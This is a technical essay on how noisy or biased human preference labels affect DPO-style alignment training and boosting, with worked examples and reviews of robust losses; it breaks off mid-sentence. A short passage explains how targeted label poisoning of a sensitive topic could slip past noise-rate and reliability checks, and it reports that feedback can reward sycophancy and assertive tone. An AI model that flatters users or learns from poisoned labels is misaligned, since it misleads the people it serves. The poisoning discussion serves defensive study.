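In an ε-mislabeled dataset, every label starts out correct and then flips with the same probability, whatever the pair:

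η = ε.

This is a model of random slips, such as clicking the wrong button. In an ω-uncertain dataset, the probability of a flip depends on how close the two responses are:

η = 1 − σ(Δ/ω) = σ(−Δ/ω).

This is a model of near-ties. A larger ω makes the annotators' choices more random at every gap.

| True reward gap Δ | ε = 0.1 | ω = 1 | ω = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 48% | 49% |
| 1 | 10% | 27% | 38% |
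| 2 | 10% | 12% | 27% |
| 5 | 10% | 0.7% | 8% |

With ω = 1, the formula is the Bradley-Terry model. If ε is below one half, the better response wins more often than it loses in both kinds of dataset, so enough labels will reveal the right order. But the two kinds of dataset distort the size of the gap differently. If ω = 2, a DPO model that fits the label frequencies perfectly learns half of each true gap. If ε = 0.1, the better response wins 90% of the time in every pair, so the model learns a margin of ln(0.9/0.1) ≈ 2.2 whether the true gap is 0.1 or 5.

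Near-ties can take many labels to resolve. At Δ = 0.1 and ω = 1, annotators choose the better response 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 votes to distinguish that from an even split with reasonable confidence. Getting such a pair wrong usually matters little. In one example from Wang and colleagues, with an average margin of 0.003, a user wants help planning a running routine and both responses ask what kind. Similarly, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and humans agreed about 70% of the time when comparing closely matched chatbots, and nearly always when one chatbot was much better.

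Gao and colleagues tested whether the kind of noise matters. They treated an 11-billion-parameter reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs of summaries and pairs of dialogue responses. They corrupted the labels by flipping them at a fixed rate, by making the choice more random when rewards were close, or by adding random errors to the rewards. They trained a smaller model with DPO on each version and measured how often its answers beat those of the model before DPO. At equal noise rates, the three kinds did about the same harm.

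Gao and colleagues found that adding 10 percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points only when the noise rate was already above 40%. Below 30%, the same increase lowered it by less than 10 points, and even at 45% noise the trained model still beat its starting point more often than not. Their most quoted result is that 10 points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points, and *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), for example, repeats it without saying at what noise rates it applies.

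The finding that the rate of noise matters more than the kind is also limited to noise that tends to cancel out over many pairs, because none of the three kinds systematically favored long, confident or flattering answers.

Both of Im and Li's models also treat a label as either right or wrong. Zhu and colleagues point out that a rejected response may contain correct reasoning steps and a chosen one may contain errors. Even a correct label can therefore push the model the wrong way on particular words.

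### Errors that follow the content

Style affects how annotators judge substance. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write answers that varied in assertiveness and complexity. An answer's assertiveness skewed how many factual errors annotators reported in it. Factual accuracy also counted too little in overall preference scores. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence that training on such feedback makes models more assertive, as one would expect if annotators reward an assertive tone. The reward models in Bai and colleagues' US elections example made a similar mistake.

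Human feedback can also reward flattery. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) reported that people sometimes prefer a well-written response that echoes their mistaken view over a correct one.

AI judges have such biases too, and researchers can measure them by editing the answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, both models from 2023, preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. All three judges also tended to change their verdict when the two answers swapped places. Developers can cancel that bias by randomizing the order, but no such remedy exists for padding because the extra length is part of the answer. GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also gave their own answers higher win rates than human judges gave them, but there was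 too little data to establish whether the models favor their own answers.

A bias toward longer responses can survive any amount of data. Suppose annotators judge by the true reward but unconsciously add 1.5 points for the longer response. If the shorter response is truly better by 1 point, annotators prefer it with probability σ(1 − 1.5), or 38%. If the longer response is better by 1 point, they prefer it with probability σ(2.5), or 92%. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the overall noise rate is 35%, which is below one half. But most labels are wrong on the pairs where the shorter response is better, and collecting more of them makes a model more certain of the wrong order.

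Xu and colleagues replace the fixed ε with one that depends on the pair. Their method, FA-DPO (Flipping-Aware DPO), assumes that an annotator first forms an honest judgment, which favors the recorded choice with probability p, and that something then flips the label with probability ε(x). The probability of the recorded label is

(1 − ε(x)) p + ε(x)(1 − p), with ε(x) = σ(w · h(x) + w₀).

The vector h(x) describes the pair, and training learns the weights w and w₀. The features in h(x) are the average and the absolute difference of the two responses' lengths, of their log-probabilities, and of their implicit rewards. Xu and colleagues chose these features because long or convoluted text is harder to judge, and because the reward difference indicates how clearly the model separates the two responses.

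The loss is minus the log of the label's probability, and its gradient weight is DPO's weight multiplied by

(1 − 2ε(x)) p / [(1 − 2ε(x)) p + ε(x)].

For the senator pair, DPO's weight is 0.88. FA-DPO lowers it to 0.43 if it estimates a 10% probability that the label was flipped, to 0.12 at 30%, and to zero at 50%. Above 50%, the update trains the model against the label.

Because the features are absolute values and averages, they stay the same when the two responses are swapped. FA-DPO can therefore learn that annotators make more mistakes on pairs with very different lengths, but not that they favor the longer response. It fits errors from difficulty better than errors from directional bias, which are the ones more data won't remove.

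Estimating the flips is also circular. Xu and colleagues prove that FA-DPO recovers the right preferences if its flip probabilities are accurate, and learns the flip probabilities quickly if its preferences are accurate. In practice neither is accurate at the start. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorize odd labels, so Xu and colleagues fit the flip model early in training and then alternate between updating the preferences and the flip probabilities.

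### Careless annotators and deliberate corruption

If a dataset records who gave each label, a developer can look for errors annotator by annotator. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's reliability from the votes alone, using an approach that goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979). The method starts with a guess at the true preference for each pair and calculates how often each annotator matched it. It then revises the guesses, giving more weight to reliable annotators, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing much.

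Weighting votes by each annotator's accuracy can beat a majority vote. For example, two annotators who are right 60% of the time might prefer response A, while one who is right 95% of the time prefers B. If their mistakes are independent and A and B were equally likely to be better before the votes, each vote for A multiplies the odds in A's favor by 1.5, for a combined factor of 2.25. The vote for B multiplies the odds in B's favor by 19, so the probability that B is better is 89%.

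Huang and colleagues also give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators split. They object that ordinary training treats a 3–2 vote like a 5–0 vote. But their formula still gives split pairs substantial weight. With equally reliable annotators and the formula's scaling constant set to 1, a 5–0 pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 pair gets 0.51. No setting lowers a split pair's weight below 0.5.

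The method assumes that each pair of answers has one true preference. Huang and colleagues describe this preference as a statistical summary of the votes, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct, but the calculation is the same under either interpretation. Someone who consistently applies different values will often disagree with the estimated preference and receive a low reliability score, just like someone who clicks at random.

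Deliberate corruption differs from carelessness because somebody chooses which labels to change. Xu and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both mention malicious labels, but only in passing. The overall noise rate is a poor measure of this danger. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs with 1,000 on some sensitive topic, 600 reversed labels are 0.6% of the data but 60% of the labels on that topic, so a model may learn the false labels as the rule. Average reliability scores may not help much either, since a contributor can be accurate on nearly everything else. A developer is more likely to notice the problem by comparing contributors and sources topic by topic, which requires a record of where each label came from.

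### When people disagree about safety

When annotators disagree about safety, they often see the same risk in an answer but differ on whether it's large enough to justify refusing. Yeh and colleagues found such disagreements among just three members of one lab, who differed over both how harmful a response was and how much potential harm mattered.

Forcing annotators to choose a response is also a problem when both are bad. In one HH-RLHF pair, the user wants to rob a neighbor's house and asks whether to go late at night. Both responses help, so however carefully the annotator chose, a model trained on the pair can only learn to prefer one way of helping a burglar over another. Yeh and colleagues attributed 39% of their "both are bad" pairs to harmful suggestions in both responses, or about one in ten pairs in the whole sample.

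Pooling labels can also hide a group's view. Suppose 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers refusing a certain request 30% of the time, and the other 20% belong to a group that prefers refusing it 90% of the time. The pooled labels favor refusal 42% of the time. A model trained on them learns a mild preference for answering, and more data from the same annotators only makes the 42% estimate more precise. This can happen even if no label is a mistake. The pooled labels look like those of one mildly divided population, so nobody could find the second group without knowing who gave which answer.

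In 2023 Lora Aroyo and colleagues, most of them at Google, released DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for conversations between people and a chatbot. In one of its two parts, 123 American raters each judged the same 350 conversations, and the dataset includes the raters' gender, age group and ethnicity. With 123 votes, a 60–40 split on one conversation has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so it's clearly different from an even split. For a subgroup of 25 raters the standard error is about 10 points, so comparing groups requires averaging over many conversations. A typical preference dataset has one or a few votes per pair and no record of who cast them, so it can't be used to tell a 60–40 split from an even one on a single pair or to compare groups of raters.

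Researchers have given opposite answers about what training should do with a minority's labels. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, treat them as something to correct. They fine-tune models that generate images, and they count both mistakes and valid tastes that most people don't share as "minority" labels. To illustrate such a taste, they showed 25 people two pictures of a girl who used to be a cat. Eighteen preferred the left one, but the recorded label marked the right one as better.

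Adaptive-DPO compares the current model with averaged earlier versions of itself. It gives a pair less weight if these versions tend to contradict the label and also differ from one another. Trained on the original data with ordinary DPO, the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.16 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality. Flipping 20% of the labels reduced this to 0.00. Adaptive-DPO scored 0.43 on the original data and 0.34 with 20% of the labels flipped.

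The best argument for this approach is that a developer often has to release one model for everyone. If 18 of 25 people prefer one picture, a model that produces similar pictures will please more people. Many minority labels are also mistakes. Zhang and colleagues didn't know who preferred which picture, so they couldn't have served the other seven people separately.

The scores are weaker evidence than they look. ImageReward learned from pooled human preferences, so a method that favors the majority should do well on it, and its scores can't show what the minority lost. Training on the chosen images without any preference loss scored 0.31, so ordinary DPO was a poor baseline here. A pooled model that learns from every vote also already reflects the majority. With an 18–7 split, DPO would learn a margin of 0.94, which corresponds to a 72% preference. Halving the weight of the seven minority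 votes would raise that to 84%, which overstates the majority's share of the votes.

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026) instead train a separate reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa. They use PRISM, a dataset of ratings that people in many countries gave to conversations with language models, often on controversial subjects. They start from a "global" reward model trained on broad preference data. They use it only to find the pairs on which a country's annotators differ from it, and explicitly don't assume that it's correct.

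| Training on a country's labels | Accuracy on all the country's test pairs | Accuracy on pairs where its labels contradict the global model |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Only pairs that contradict the global model | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| The same, with less weight on the largest contradictions | 62.7% | 40.6% |

These figures are averages over the seven countries for the smaller of Oh and colleagues' two reward models. The global model alone got 58.6% of all test pairs right. Training only on labels that contradicted the global model taught the models what was distinctive about each country but made them less accurate than guessing overall. Giving the largest contradictions less weight fixed this. Oh and colleagues reason that a small disagreement with the global model is likely to be a real cultural difference, while a very large one is more likely an inconsistent label.

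The best argument for separate models is that a group's disagreement with the majority may reflect different values rather than noise. If the group's members consistently prefer another answer, a model for that group can learn this without making anyone else's answers worse. Most of the measured benefit came from using separate models, since ordinary training on a country's own labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 62.1%, while the best tuned version of Oh and colleagues' method reached 63.4%.

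But a country is a rough stand-in for a person's values, and small groups provide little data. Separate models also suit matters of taste better than matters of safety. If a request could endanger someone else, that person has a stake in the answer whichever group the user belongs to, so somebody still has to decide whose threshold applies. Discounting the minority's labels also settles that question in the majority's favor, usually without anyone noticing.

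| Structure | Sign by which to recognize it | Does more data average it away? |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The annotator changes the label on a second look; errors are as common on easy pairs as on close ones | Yes, if fewer than half of the labels are reversed |
| Near-tie | Repeated votes split almost evenly | Yes, but it can take thousands of votes |
| Two bad responses | Annotators choose "both are bad" when they have the option | No; a good response has to be added |
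| Errors from difficulty | Errors rise with length or complexity, without favoring either response | Yes, if most labels are right on every kind of pair |
| Bias toward a style, source or flattery | The preferred response changes when only the style or the named source changes | No; the model learns the bias more firmly |
| Careless annotator | One person disagrees with colleagues on all topics | Yes, if enough careful annotators label similar pairs |
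| Deliberate corruption | Contradictions cluster by topic, contributor or source | No, if the corrupted share of the topic stays the same |
| Difference of judgment | Splits persist on a second look and may follow groups of raters | No; more data measures the split more precisely |

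## Why can mislabeled pairs take over training?

Even random labeling errors, which average out over enough data, can contribute most of the gradient. Suppose a model has already learned the right pattern, and 20 of 100 preference pairs have flipped labels. Its margin is 2 on each of the 80 clean pairs and −2 on each of the flipped ones.

| Loss | Weight of one clean pair | Weight of one flipped pair | All 80 clean pairs | All 20 flipped pairs | Flipped pairs' share |
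|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (AdaBoost) | 0.135 | 7.39 | 10.8 | 147.8 | 93% |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.119 | 0.881 | 9.5 | 17.6 | 65% |
| Sigmoid | 0.105 | 0.105 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 20% |

When a clean pair has a margin of m and a flipped pair has a margin of −m, the flipped pair gets e^m times as much weight under DPO's loss and e^(2m) times as much under the exponential loss. Flipped pairs therefore gain influence as the model improves and m grows. If 20% of the pairs are flipped, they would supply 93% of the weight under DPO at margins of 4 and −4. Under the sigmoid loss they would always supply 20%, because that loss gives equal weight to margins of m and −m.

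### Where the margin settles

A share of 65% sounds as if DPO would soon teach the model the wrong answer, but it need not. Suppose the 100 pairs are so alike that the model can't tell them apart, so training can only raise or lower one shared margin m. The correct labels push it up with a total weight proportional to (1 − ε)σ(−m), and the flipped labels push it down with εσ(m). The two balance at

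m = log((1 − ε)/ε),

which is about 1.4 when ε is 20%. A model at m = 2 has overshot this point, so the flipped pairs outweigh the clean ones and the margin falls. It stops falling at 1.4, where the flipped pairs supply exactly half of the weight. The model still ranks every pair correctly, but with less confidence. Its probability for the better response is now σ(1.4), or 80%, which is how often the recorded labels favor that response.

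Statisticians call a loss proper if its average is lowest when the predicted probability equals the true one. *Composite Binary Losses* (Reid and Williamson, 2010) analyzes this family, which includes the logistic loss. The exponential loss balances at half the logistic loss's margin, about 0.7, so it also gets the sign right. The sigmoid loss has no balance point here, so training keeps raising the margin, but more and more slowly. With 49% noise, the logistic loss would still settle at a margin of 0.04, just above zero.

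The balance gives the wrong answer when errors depend on the content of the pairs. For example, if 60% of the labels on a sensitive topic are reversed, the margin settles at log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.4. The sigmoid loss would do worse because it would keep lowering the margin.

Memorization removes the balance. A model that can tell the pairs apart can give each its own margin, and if each pair appears with only one label, memorizing a flipped label lowers the loss. Suppose the clean pairs have reached a margin of 4 while the flipped ones are still at −2. The flipped pairs then account for 92% of DPO's gradient weight, and little stops the model from fitting them one by one.

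A model can also be too simple to give each pair the right margin. It then can't fit some pairs better without fitting others worse, and noise can change which pairs it fits poorly.

### Long and Servedio's four examples

By the late 1990s, several experiments had found that AdaBoost could do badly on noisy data. Researchers usually blamed its exponential weighting, and some developed milder versions, including LogitBoost, which uses the logistic loss, and MadaBoost, which keeps an example's weight constant once its margin is negative. Long and Servedio (2010) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that milder convex losses can fail too.

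The theorem covers every smooth convex loss that never rises with the margin and approaches zero as the margin grows, including the exponential loss, the logistic loss and MadaBoost's loss. For any such loss and any noise rate above zero and below 50%, there is a dataset that a weighted vote of simple rules can classify perfectly, but after labels are randomly flipped at that rate, the vote that minimizes the loss gets half of the original examples wrong.

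The proof needs only two features and four examples, all with the correct label "positive":

- a "large margin" example at (1, 0);
- a "puller" at (γ, 5γ), where γ is a small number;
- two identical "penalizers" at (γ, −γ).

The model scores an example as α₁ times its first feature plus α₂ times its second, and predicts "positive" if the score is above zero. Any positive α₁ with α₂ = 0 classifies all four examples correctly. The results below use the logistic loss, 20% noise and γ = 0.05.

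| Model | Score, large margin | Score, puller | Score, penalizers | Average loss on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear model using only the first feature | 1.67 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.628 |
| Best linear model (α₁ = 1.64, α₂ = 2.60) | 1.64 | 0.73 | −0.05 | 0.615 |
| A model free to choose each score | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0.500 |

The linear model with the lowest loss misclassifies both penalizers. To give the three small examples a score of 1.39 using the first feature alone, α₁ would have to be about 28. The large-margin example would then also score 28, and each flipped copy of it would add a loss of about 28. Noise therefore keeps α₁ small, and the best remaining way to reduce the loss is to use the second feature. This raises the puller's score five times as much as it lowers each penalizer's. Because there are only two penalizers, the reduction in loss on the puller outweighs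 the increase on them. Without noise, α₁ could grow large enough to make all four scores positive.

The theorem lets the dataset depend on the noise rate, so it doesn't imply that a little noise ruins every dataset. In this example, the failure appears at 20% noise once γ is below about 0.07. At 1% noise, it appears only when γ is below about 0.0085, where the penalizers' features are more than 100 times smaller than the large-margin example's. Long and Servedio leave open whether convex boosters can tolerate noise at rates that depend on the margin separating the clean data.

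Two common precautions don't prevent this failure in boosters. Stopping early fails because Long and Servedio can rotate the four examples so that the first round of boosting already reaches the bad solution. Limiting the total size of the votes fails on a different dataset, where the limit keeps every margin so close to zero that the loss is almost a straight line. Enlarging a correct margin then reduces the loss about as much as fixing an error does.

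Another experiment used 21 yes-or-no features and 4,000 examples built on the same plan. A majority vote of the features classifies every example correctly. With 10% of the labels flipped, the average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost. Weaker emphasis on errors helped a little, but MadaBoost still did poorly even though it caps each example's weight at 1, so capping the weights isn't enough to prevent this failure.

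### Is the loss or the model to blame?

Reid and Williamson's paper also proves that no convex proper loss is robust to this kind of noise. Williamson later co-wrote a defense of these losses, *What killed the Convex Booster?* (Mansour, Nock and Williamson, 2022), which starts from an apparent paradox. Minimizing a proper loss is supposed to recover the true label probabilities. With 20% noise, the true probability of "positive" is 80% for each of the four examples, and a model that predicted this would make no mistakes. Yet minimizing the loss gives a classifier no better than a coin flip.

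They resolve it by changing the model and keeping the loss. Their boosting algorithm, ModaBoost, can build linear models, decision trees or nearest-neighbor classifiers, among others. They ran it on Long and Servedio's data with four proper losses. The linear models fell to 50% accuracy once γ was small enough, while the trees and nearest-neighbor classifiers found the optimal probabilities at every noise rate. Unlike the linear model, these models can reach the last row of the table above.

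This diagnosis is convincing, but the test is easy for trees. Every correct label is "positive", so a tree with no branches gives the optimal prediction. The training data also contain every possible example, each with both correct and flipped labels in the right proportions. Mansour and colleagues acknowledge that they don't study generalization, so their experiment can't show whether a flexible model would memorize flipped labels that it sees only once.

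Long and Servedio had already given much of the explanation. They wrote that linear models force a choice between many errors with small loss and a few with large loss, and that a model free to choose any score could make the loss equally small on all errors by lowering its confidence everywhere. They also pointed to boosting algorithms that provably tolerate random noise by building branching programs, which resemble decision trees with merged branches. The two sides agree on the mathematics, so their dispute is mostly about what to blame.

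Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023) state in the published version of their paper, *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, that neither losses nor algorithms are at fault. That goes too far as practical advice. A developer who has to use a linear model, perhaps because it is easy to interpret, can't fix the problem by switching to trees. The earlier version concedes that such a developer might need to change the loss, even to one that isn't convex.

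### Giving up on some examples

Freund's BrownBoost makes that change. Its user sets a target error rate, the fraction of training examples that the algorithm may give up on. Time runs from 0 to 1 during training, and each example's weight depends on both its margin and the time. At any moment the weights form a bell curve over the margins. The curve starts wide, with its peak at a negative margin, then narrows and moves toward zero. An example that is slightly wrong early on gets a high weight, but if its margin is still far below zero later, its weight shrinks to almost nothing.

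*Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (Cheamanunkul, Ettinger and Freund, 2014) tested it on data like Long and Servedio's, with 1,600 training examples. Errors on new examples, measured against their true labels, were as follows.

| Labels flipped in training | AdaBoost | LogitBoost | BrownBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 23% | 22% | 0% |
| 20% | 23% | 23% | 3% |
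| 30% | 24% | 24% | 9% |

Every column uses the same linear model class, so changing the loss can also fix the failure. BrownBoost's advantage shrinks when the data are less contrived. On a version with a wider gap between the classes, all three algorithms had at most 2% error at 10% noise. On satellite images with 20% noise, BrownBoost scored 0.975 on a standard measure of ranking quality (1 is perfect), compared with 0.968 for AdaBoost and 0.970 for LogitBoost. With the original labels, BrownBoost scored 0.977 and the other two scored 0.983.

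BrownBoost also needs a good guess at the noise rate. With 20% of the labels flipped, a target error rate of 22% produced a classifier with no errors on the true training labels, while a target of 18% produced one that got 34% of them wrong. Cheamanunkul and colleagues reduce this difficulty by starting with a target of zero and raising it slightly whenever training gets stuck. Training on human preference labels would require a procedure like this, because their noise rate is hard to estimate.

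### A robust loss that fails on clean data

Long and Servedio's theorem doesn't cover the unhinged loss, 1 − m, because this loss never levels off at zero. The weights of a linear model trained with it point toward the average of the examples (after reversing the sign of those with negative labels), and in Long and Servedio's four-example problem, this average classifies all four correctly. Randomly flipping labels shortens the average but doesn't change its direction, so the classifications stay the same at any noise rate below 50%.

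But the average can point the wrong way even without noise. *The perils of being unhinged* (Long and Servedio, 2021) gives an example with three points, all labeled positive. A quarter of the data are at (1, 0), a quarter almost exactly at (0, 1), and half at (γ, −2γ). With γ = 0.05, the average is about (0.29, 0.20), which gives the last point a score of −0.006, so the model gets half of the data wrong. The first feature alone would classify everything correctly. The unhinged loss is robust here only in the sense that noise doesn't make its answer worse.

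The points in the first two groups are long and already correct, but under the unhinged loss they keep influencing training as strongly as before, while the misclassified half gets no extra weight. A booster can therefore keep choosing the same simple rule forever. Under the logistic loss, the influence of the correct points would fade and the errors would dominate until the model fixed them. Long and Servedio describe this emphasis on misclassified examples as the key to AdaBoost's ability to boost. They add that the unhinged loss has given reasonable accuracy on natural data, so its failure here may be as unusual in practice as the one in their earlier theorem.

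### How much noise can preference training tolerate?

Im and Li prove a more encouraging result for ordinary preference losses, including those of DPO and IPO, with no correction for noise. In their setup, a language model turns each prompt into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents it. The embeddings form two clusters, and the response that is better for one cluster is worse for the other. Training adjusts the model's last layer for a limited time. If s measures how tightly each cluster is concentrated and N is the number of training pairs, the guarantee holds for noise rates up to

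½ − C · (2 + s)/s · √(log N / N),

where C is a constant, provided that the two clusters also point in sufficiently different directions. Within this range, the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero. One of the main steps in the proof uses C = 1.5, which gives a rough idea of the limits.

| Training pairs | Tight clusters (s = 1) | Loose clusters (s = 1/8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 13% | no guarantee |
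| 10,000 | 36% | no guarantee |
| 1,000,000 | 48% | 41% |

Training can tolerate noise close to 50% if there is enough well-separated data. The number of pairs needed grows at least in proportion to 1/(s²(1 − 2ε)²), so going from 10% to 40% noise takes about 16 times as much data.

The proof works because it covers only early training. All margins start at zero, so every pair initially has nearly the same weight under any of these losses, and the flipped pairs haven't yet gained the extra weight they had in the example with 100 pairs. The model moves toward the difference between the average embeddings of the two label groups, much as it would under the unhinged loss, and random flips mainly shorten that difference. The theorem therefore supports brief training on noisy labels, but it doesn't show that DPO stays safe once the margins have spread.

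To test the theory on a real model, Im and Li fine-tuned all the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B, a public language model, on two sets of statements from Anthropic, one about a desire to remove safety precautions and the other about a willingness to make "acausal trades" (deals between parties who can't communicate). They flipped between 0 and 50% of the labels and trained with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss. Accuracy held up at higher noise rates on the acausal-trade set, where the average embeddings of the two groups were 18.3 units apart, than on the safety set, where they were 5.1 units apart.

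The distance also depends on the model. On the safety set, it was 3.3 for a smaller Llama model and 7.2 for a version of the 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. The smaller model was the least robust to noise, and the instruction-following model was the most robust. Im and Li suggest measuring this distance before training and choosing a noise-aware loss if it is small. Two behaviors are too few to tell whether safety judgments are generally harder to separate than others, but a developer could check this for a particular dataset and model.

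Im and Li also expect their theorem to hold when the chance of a flip varies between pairs, with the average noise rate in place of ε. That is plausible if the variation is unrelated to content. But suppose annotators mislabel 10% of one cluster and 70% of the other. The average is 40%, which the theorem could allow, yet most labels in the second cluster are wrong. The model will learn the wrong answer there unless the two clusters point in nearly opposite directions.

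### From linear models to language models

Some reward models are built by freezing a language model and training only a final linear layer that turns its embedding into a score. Long and Servedio's theorem applies directly to these models because their features are fixed. If the embeddings have the shape that makes training fail, adding more data of the same kind won't prevent the failure. The theorem doesn't establish how often real preference data have that shape, and Im and Li's experiments suggest that many preference datasets may not.

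Full fine-tuning also changes the features, so the model has much more freedom to give each kind of pair an appropriate margin. The forced tradeoff between pullers and penalizers should then matter less, as Mansour and colleagues' results with trees would suggest. But this freedom also makes memorization easier. The trees were trained on every example with both labels, so they could learn that 80% of the labels were positive. A preference dataset usually has only one or a few votes per pair, so a model has to infer that percentage from similar pairs, and it can lower its training loss further by memorizing the exceptions.

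For a large language model, random flips therefore probably become dangerous later in training than in Long and Servedio's examples. While the model is learning patterns that many pairs share, the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. Once it has learned those patterns, the remaining pairs with negative margins get most of DPO's gradient weight, and further passes increasingly fit those pairs, including the mislabeled ones. Stopping before that point can protect a model under any of these losses, but it also leaves the model less time to learn correctly labeled pairs that it finds hard.

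## How well do noise-robust losses work?

A developer who doesn't want to stop training early can change the loss instead. The methods differ mainly in what the developer must know in advance. cDPO and rDPO require the noise rate. Symmetric losses work even when the rate is unknown, as long as it is below one half. Other methods use the margins to decide which labels to distrust, and a few can train on a reversed label.

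### Correcting for a known noise rate

Eric Mitchell's conservative DPO (cDPO, 2023) treats every label as right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε:

loss = −(1 − ε) log σ(m) − ε log σ(−m).

Xu and colleagues note that the gradient weight is σ(−m) − ε, which is DPO's weight minus a constant. With ε at 0.2, the weight reaches zero at a margin of 1.4 and turns negative above it, so training never pushes the model's confidence in any one label above 80%. This limits how firmly the model can memorize a flipped label.

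But the subtraction removes most of the weight from pairs that the model ranks as labeled, and little from pairs it ranks the other way. With ε at 0.1, a pair at m = −2 gets about 41 times the weight of a pair at m = 2, compared with 7.4 times under DPO. cDPO also shrinks margins that the noise has already shrunk. If 20% of the labels are flipped and the model can't tell those pairs from the rest, DPO settles at 80% confidence in the better response, a margin of 1.4. With ε at 0.2, cDPO settles at 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%, a margin of 0.75.

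rDPO, which Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan published in 2024, tries to undo the shrinkage. It looks for a corrected loss L that gives back the ordinary loss, ℓ(m) = −log σ(m), after averaging over the flips. A pair that would have margin m under its true label has margin m in the data with probability 1 − ε and −m with probability ε. L therefore has to satisfy two equations, one for each possible true label:

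(1 − ε) L(m) + ε L(−m) = ℓ(m)

(1 − ε) L(−m) + ε L(m) = ℓ(−m)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, gets rid of L(−m). What remains on the left is [(1 − ε)² − ε²] L(m), and the bracket equals 1 − 2ε. So

L(m) = [(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

The gradient weight is σ(−m) + ε/(1 − 2ε), so rDPO adds a constant to DPO's weight, while cDPO subtracts a constant. In the earlier example of 80 clean pairs at m = 2 and 20 flipped pairs at m = −2, rDPO gives each clean pair a weight of 0.45 and each flipped pair 1.21. The clean pairs push the model in the right direction with a total weight of 36.2, and the flipped pairs push it in the wrong direction with 24.3. The difference is 11.9, exactly what DPO would give for 100 clean pairs at m = 2.

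The correction breaks down near 50% noise because 1 − 2ε approaches zero. The added constant is 0.33 at 20% noise, 2 at 40% and 24.5 at 49%. Correct and flipped labels then have large, opposite and almost equal effects on training, and chance imbalances in the data can swamp the small difference between them. The amount of data needed to compensate grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so 40% noise requires about 25 times as much data as clean labels, and 49% requires about 2,500 times as much.

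A wrong guess at ε also does more harm there. If the true rate is 40% and the developer enters 45%, the average loss becomes 1.5ℓ(m) − 0.5ℓ(−m), which keeps falling as m grows, so nothing limits the margins. Even with the right ε, the corrected loss on a single pair has no minimum. The guarantee holds for an average over flips, but each pair in the training data has only one label, so a model that memorizes can keep lowering its rDPO loss by fitting that label more firmly.

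### Symmetric losses

Let K be the constant that f(m) + f(−m) always equals under a symmetric loss f. If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, the average loss on a pair is

(1 − ε) f(m) + ε f(−m) = (1 − ε) f(m) + ε [K − f(m)] = (1 − 2ε) f(m) + εK.

Label flips therefore multiply the clean loss by a positive number and add a constant. A model with a lower loss than another on clean labels also has a lower loss on noisy ones, so we can compare the two without knowing ε.

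Nishimori and colleagues use this property in SymPO (Symmetric Preference Optimization), which replaces DPO's logistic loss with either the sigmoid loss or the ramp loss, a sloping line that goes flat at both ends. They prove that, with unlimited data, the trained model improves on the starting model. However, symmetric losses recover only which of two responses is better, not by how much.

They also try to extend the proof to uneven noise, where labels flip at one rate when the first response is better and at another rate otherwise. Swapping the two responses reverses the label but leaves the margin unchanged, so they shuffle the order within each pair, which gives both kinds of pair the same average flip rate. This works for an annotator who favors the response on the left, provided the original left-right order was random.

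Shuffling the order of the answers isn't enough to handle the paper's own example, an annotator who prefers GPT-4's answers to GPT-3.5's regardless of quality. Suppose GPT-4's answer is better in 80% of pairs and the annotator always picks it. After shuffling, the average flip rate is 20% in both positions, but every error still falls on a pair where GPT-3.5's answer was better. A model that always ranks GPT-4's answer higher matches all the labels, while a perfectly accurate model contradicts 20% of them, so training will favor the biased model.

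The example fails even if the annotator is usually right. If 40% of the labels are flipped on pairs where GPT-3.5 gave the better answer, and none on the others, the factor 1 − 2ε is 0.2 for the first group and 1 for the second. A model that wrongly ranks 12% of all pairs, all in the first group, then gets a lower loss than a model that wrongly ranks 8% of all pairs, all in the second. The lemma equalizes average flip rates, but the two-line proof requires the same rate on every pair. Nishimori and colleagues leave noise that depends on the pair to future work.

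### Losses that discount contradicted pairs

ROPO (Robust Preference Optimization) mixes the sigmoid loss with DPO's loss in a ratio of 14 to 1. The full method also filters out suspicious pairs. Dr. DPO (Distributionally Robustifying DPO) minimizes

−β′ log[mean of σ(m)^(1/β′)],

which is the tilted DPO loss with t = −1/β′. Its name can mislead, because distributionally robust optimization normally raises the weight of high-loss examples and Dr. DPO lowers it. With β′ = 1, a tilt of −1, it amounts to the sigmoid loss when computed over the whole dataset.

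Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, introduce Hölder-DPO. Ordinary DPO fits the label distribution by minimizing a measure of mismatch called the KL divergence, which is very sensitive to outliers. They replace it with a more tolerant measure from robust statistics, which leads to the loss

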